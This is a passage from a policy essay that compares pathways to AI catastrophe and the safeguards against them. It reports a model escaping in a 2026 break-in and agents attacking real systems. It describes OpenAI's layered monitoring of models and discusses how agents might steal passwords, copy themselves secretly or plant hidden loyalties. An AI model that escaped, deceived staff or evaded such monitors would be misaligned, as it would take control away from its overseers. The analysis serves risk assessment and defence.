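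The EU code comes closest to including a slow loss of control. The examples that companies must consider include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. But a company may decide that its model doesn't create a systemic risk of this kind. The code also counts a risk as more serious if it could develop too fast for people to respond. A slow loss of control wouldn't meet that criterion, though it would still count as serious because it would be hard to reverse.

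The omission makes sense because a company can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but testing one model could not show that a country will stop needing its workers. That depends on thousands of firms and many different models. Tax authorities, statistics agencies and parliaments are better placed to deal with this risk, so its absence from these documents is a problem mainly if nobody else takes responsibility for it.

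An AI-enabled coup could also fall outside California's definition. If a chief executive openly ordered AI systems to help seize power, the systems would be acting under human direction and would not be evading their user's control. Weapons with a secret loyalty would probably meet the definition, because they would be evading the control of the army that used them. The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

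Strategic dominance appears mostly as AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold at full automation of research by AI, or at several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is well short of that threshold.

### Why the likeliest danger may not come first

The value of a safeguard depends on how much risk it removes, which can be very different from the size of the risk. Suppose that an AI-enabled coup has a 2 percent chance over some period, and that a major war caused by an AI mistake has a 6 percent chance. These numbers are invented. Limits on automated weapons might cut the risk of a coup by a tenth, while extra checks on intelligence reports might cut the risk of war by only a fiftieth. Better testing of military AI might cut both by a twentieth. If the two dangers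 do not overlap, the reductions in percentage points are

- limits on automated weapons: 2 × 1/10 = 0.2
- checks on intelligence: 6 × 1/50 = 0.12
- better testing: (2 + 6) × 1/20 = 0.4.

In this example, war is three times as likely as a coup, but the measure against coups removes more risk than the checks on intelligence do. The checks would remove more only if they cut the risk of war by more than a thirtieth. Testing removes the most risk because it reduces the chance of both war and a coup.

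This treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Someone who cares mainly about permanent harm would also ask how often each event would lead to it. If one war in a hundred ended in irreversible collapse, war would contribute 0.06 percentage points of permanent risk. If half of all successful coups became permanent, coups would contribute a full percentage point, about 17 times as much. But someone who cares mainly about deaths in the next 20 years could reasonably put war first.

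The example also assumes that a blocked coup does not happen some other way, but a determined plotter or a misaligned AI might try a different route. If half of the coups prevented by limits on weapons went ahead by other means, the benefit would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 points, which is less than the benefit of checking intelligence. Accidents are easier to prevent in this respect, because nobody is trying to cause them.

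A danger that is further away may also need attention sooner. The time left before work has to start is

years until the danger arrives − years the safeguard takes.

If AI could take over a company's computers in three years and good monitoring takes one year to build, there are two years to spare. If fully automated armies are 12 years away but agreeing on limits and redesigning the weapons would take 15, the work is already three years late. These figures are also invented, but armed forces do keep their equipment for decades, and a weapon is much harder to change once thousands of units use it.

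Some dangers could reasonably wait if a clear warning were sure to come first, but developers who add safeguards only once a model seems dangerous are relying on their own ability to judge it. The Hugging Face break-in suggests how this can go wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

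Finally, additional researchers tend to make more difference on a problem that few people are working on, because the first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements. But a problem may have few researchers because nobody has found a useful way to work on it, which is partly true of gradual disempowerment.

### Comparing the pathways

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence about each pathway, and some are very uncertain. The first column of pathways includes manipulating a company's own staff.

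| Test | Takeover from inside an AI company | Takeover or coup with automated forces | War started by mistake | Mass persuasion | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Very uncertain, since no agent is known to have sought lasting power | Low while people still command | Hard to estimate, but there was a near miss in 2026 | Some influence likely; decisive influence only in close contests so far | Partial loss plausible; permanent loss disputed |
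| Severity | Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Permanent rule by AI or by a few people | Anything from a clash at sea to nuclear war | Usually limited, unless the winner abolishes elections | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps with no deaths |
| How soon | Possibly within a few years | Important units well before whole armies | Already possible | Already possible on a small scale | Probably decades, but sooner if AI replaces workers quickly |
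| Reversibility | Good at first, poor once the AI shapes its successors | Poor once the forces obey | Most societies recover from wars, but perhaps not from the largest | Good while elections are free | Good while people still enforce the law |
| Warning | Very little without monitoring | Years of weapons purchases, then a sudden attack | Perhaps only minutes | Polls and frequent elections | Many years of ambiguous signs |
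| Attention in the rules above | High | Low | Very low | Mixed | Very low |
| What effort could achieve | Companies can improve monitoring and containment now | Designers can build in limits before weapons enter service | Checking sources is fairly cheap | Rules may add little, because reaching voters is already hard | Better statistics now; remedies would need wide political support |

The case for starting with AI companies is mainly practical. The danger could come soon, the work can begin immediately, and without it there might be no warning. Takeover need not be likely for this case to hold, but the chance must be more than negligible. If the chance were only 0.1 percent, a measure that removed a tenth of it would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, much less than the checks on intelligence in the earlier example. Only the much greater severity of a takeover could then justify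 putting it first. A sceptic such as Steckler might therefore accept everything else in the table and still begin with accidents.

Automated forces come next. They may take longer to become dangerous, but legislators and designers have to act before the weapons are in use. That work could take a long time because the people buying the weapons are also the ones whose power would most need limits.

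Some remedies for gradual disempowerment have an early deadline, even though the process is slow and therefore easy to leave until last. Voters who still earn most of the country's income are in a much better position to demand a share of the wealth from AI than voters whose work is no longer needed.

Mass persuasion probably deserves less attention than it gets in some of these documents. That could change if many people began taking political advice from one or two chatbots.

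### What researchers and companies recommend

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, recommends starting with limited rules. He is concerned with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wants companies to take voluntary precautions and governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose the least burden necessary. He argues that regulations often backfire, can destroy economic value, and force compliance on people who doubt the risks and may be right.

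Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be necessary, but he would first want better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, with enough detail to write rules that might work. Waiting for such evidence suits dangers that become visible while they are still small better than it suits a coup or a takeover, where the first clear evidence might come too late. The break-ins of 2026, which happened after he published the essay, show that agents will sometimes attack real systems, but not that they want to take over. The break-ins seem to justify strict rules on how companies contain and monitor their models, which would fit his preference for narrow measures.

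Amodei has also long argued that the United States should not sell advanced AI chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* instead emphasizes three dangers of racing to build superintelligence: a rival could win, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. The paper advises the United States to put safety first, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. According to the paper, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

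An agreement to slow down could reduce several dangers at once by giving companies and armies more time to test what they build. Compliance would be difficult to check because satellites can't count AI capabilities as they can missile silos, and the paper notes that existing measurements of those capabilities are imprecise. It also suggests that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Each country would then have to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

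In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another way to set priorities, by asking what could safely wait until people have superintelligent help. They argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does and some solutions have to be in place before then. One such solution is an agreement to share power, which countries are more likely to accept while none of them knows who will be ahead.

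They illustrate the time pressure by imagining the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. AI advisers could speed up part of such a decision, but the people involved would still need time to think and argue.

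MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend preparing institutions in advance. They want to spread data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, keep advanced AI available to many parties, build AI tools that help groups make decisions, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use good AI. The first measure would make it harder for one company or leader to dominate. But wider access to advanced AI could help people who want to make weapons, so the right policy depends partly on which danger is greater.

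In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for a more direct limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit that worked would reduce every danger that depends on AI being far ahead of its opponents, including many of Bostrom's and Karnofsky's scenarios. It would do much less to reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, because cheap AI of roughly human ability could still replace most workers.

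### Whether frightening stories help

People who agree about the danger often disagree about how to describe it. Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his view, they used language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities, even though the real danger was much closer. Steckler makes a similar point about officials.

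This is plausible, but the cause of the change is hard to establish, because a new American administration also took office and competition with China became a bigger political issue. Amodei is not a neutral judge, because his company would have to obey any strict rules that followed. He opens his own essay with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*, so he evidently thinks such stories have some use.

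Yudkowsky and Soares chose to tell a story because many people find it hard to imagine how a computer program could defeat humanity. This approach has at least one good precedent. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. He asked his most senior general whether something like that could really happen, and a week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In 1984, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

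The film helped because Reagan asked an expert to check it and the weakness turned out to be real. Stories are much less reliable as evidence of how likely something is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations were together. Two events can never be more likely together than one of them is alone, but the second group gave a higher probability because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

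A detailed takeover story can lead people to overestimate a danger, because each convincing detail makes the story feel more likely but actually makes it less likely. People can also underestimate a danger that doesn't make a good story. Gradual disempowerment, for example, has no villain or dramatic final scene, which may be part of why it gets so little attention. Scenarios are therefore most useful for finding weak points, such as a general who accepts an AI's report without asking where it came from, and are a poor way to decide which danger deserves the most money.

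### Safeguards that help with several dangers

No safeguard helps with every pathway, but some help with more than one. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in is a good example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces.
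2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and what it did.
3. If the system finds that the model has probably broken through an important security barrier, it alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams should pause the activity if they cannot definitely rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI combines it with alignment training, which should make models less likely to misbehave, and with security measures that limit what the models can access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before they continue it.

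Monitoring of this kind could catch an agent that steals passwords, secretly runs copies of itself or plants a hidden loyalty in a later model. It might also catch one that deceives the company's staff. But it would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, in which each system does what its users ask. It also would not stop the chief executive from staging a coup if the chief executive could switch the monitoring off.

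Protection against a company's own leaders has to involve people they do not control. SB 53 partly provides this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers. These rules would help against a misaligned model as well as a plot by executives, but they are limited by the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out some kinds of coup.

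Measures that reduce one danger can increase another. The EU code recommends limiting how many people have direct access to an unreleased model's weights, which makes theft and sabotage harder but also means fewer people can notice if a leader tampers with the model. The code partly makes up for this by requiring independent experts to test models, unless a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Those experts would need enough access to check the model for a hidden loyalty as well as for an ability to make weapons.

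Other safeguards help against only one or two dangers. Checking the source of an intelligence report can prevent a mistaken war, and a public investment fund can protect people who lose their wages, but neither would stop a misaligned AI. Requiring a second person to approve a military order would help against a coup or a mistaken attack, but not against an AI that had taken control of the weapons directly.

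Several narrow measures can remove more risk for the same money than one measure with several uses. In the earlier example, better testing removed 0.4 points of risk, while the two narrower measures together removed 0.32. If testing costs £3 million and each narrow measure costs £1 million, a funder with £3 million could pay for both narrow measures and have £1 million left. This would remove more risk than testing if the remaining £1 million removed more than 0.08 points.

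The precautions AI companies are taking do the least to prevent gradual disempowerment, so it needs separate work. National statistics agencies could begin by collecting the figures that Kulveit and colleagues want on AI's share of important decisions, and by recording how often people overrule AI. This would cost much less than monitoring the largest models. It would also let voters see whether they were losing influence in time to do something about it.
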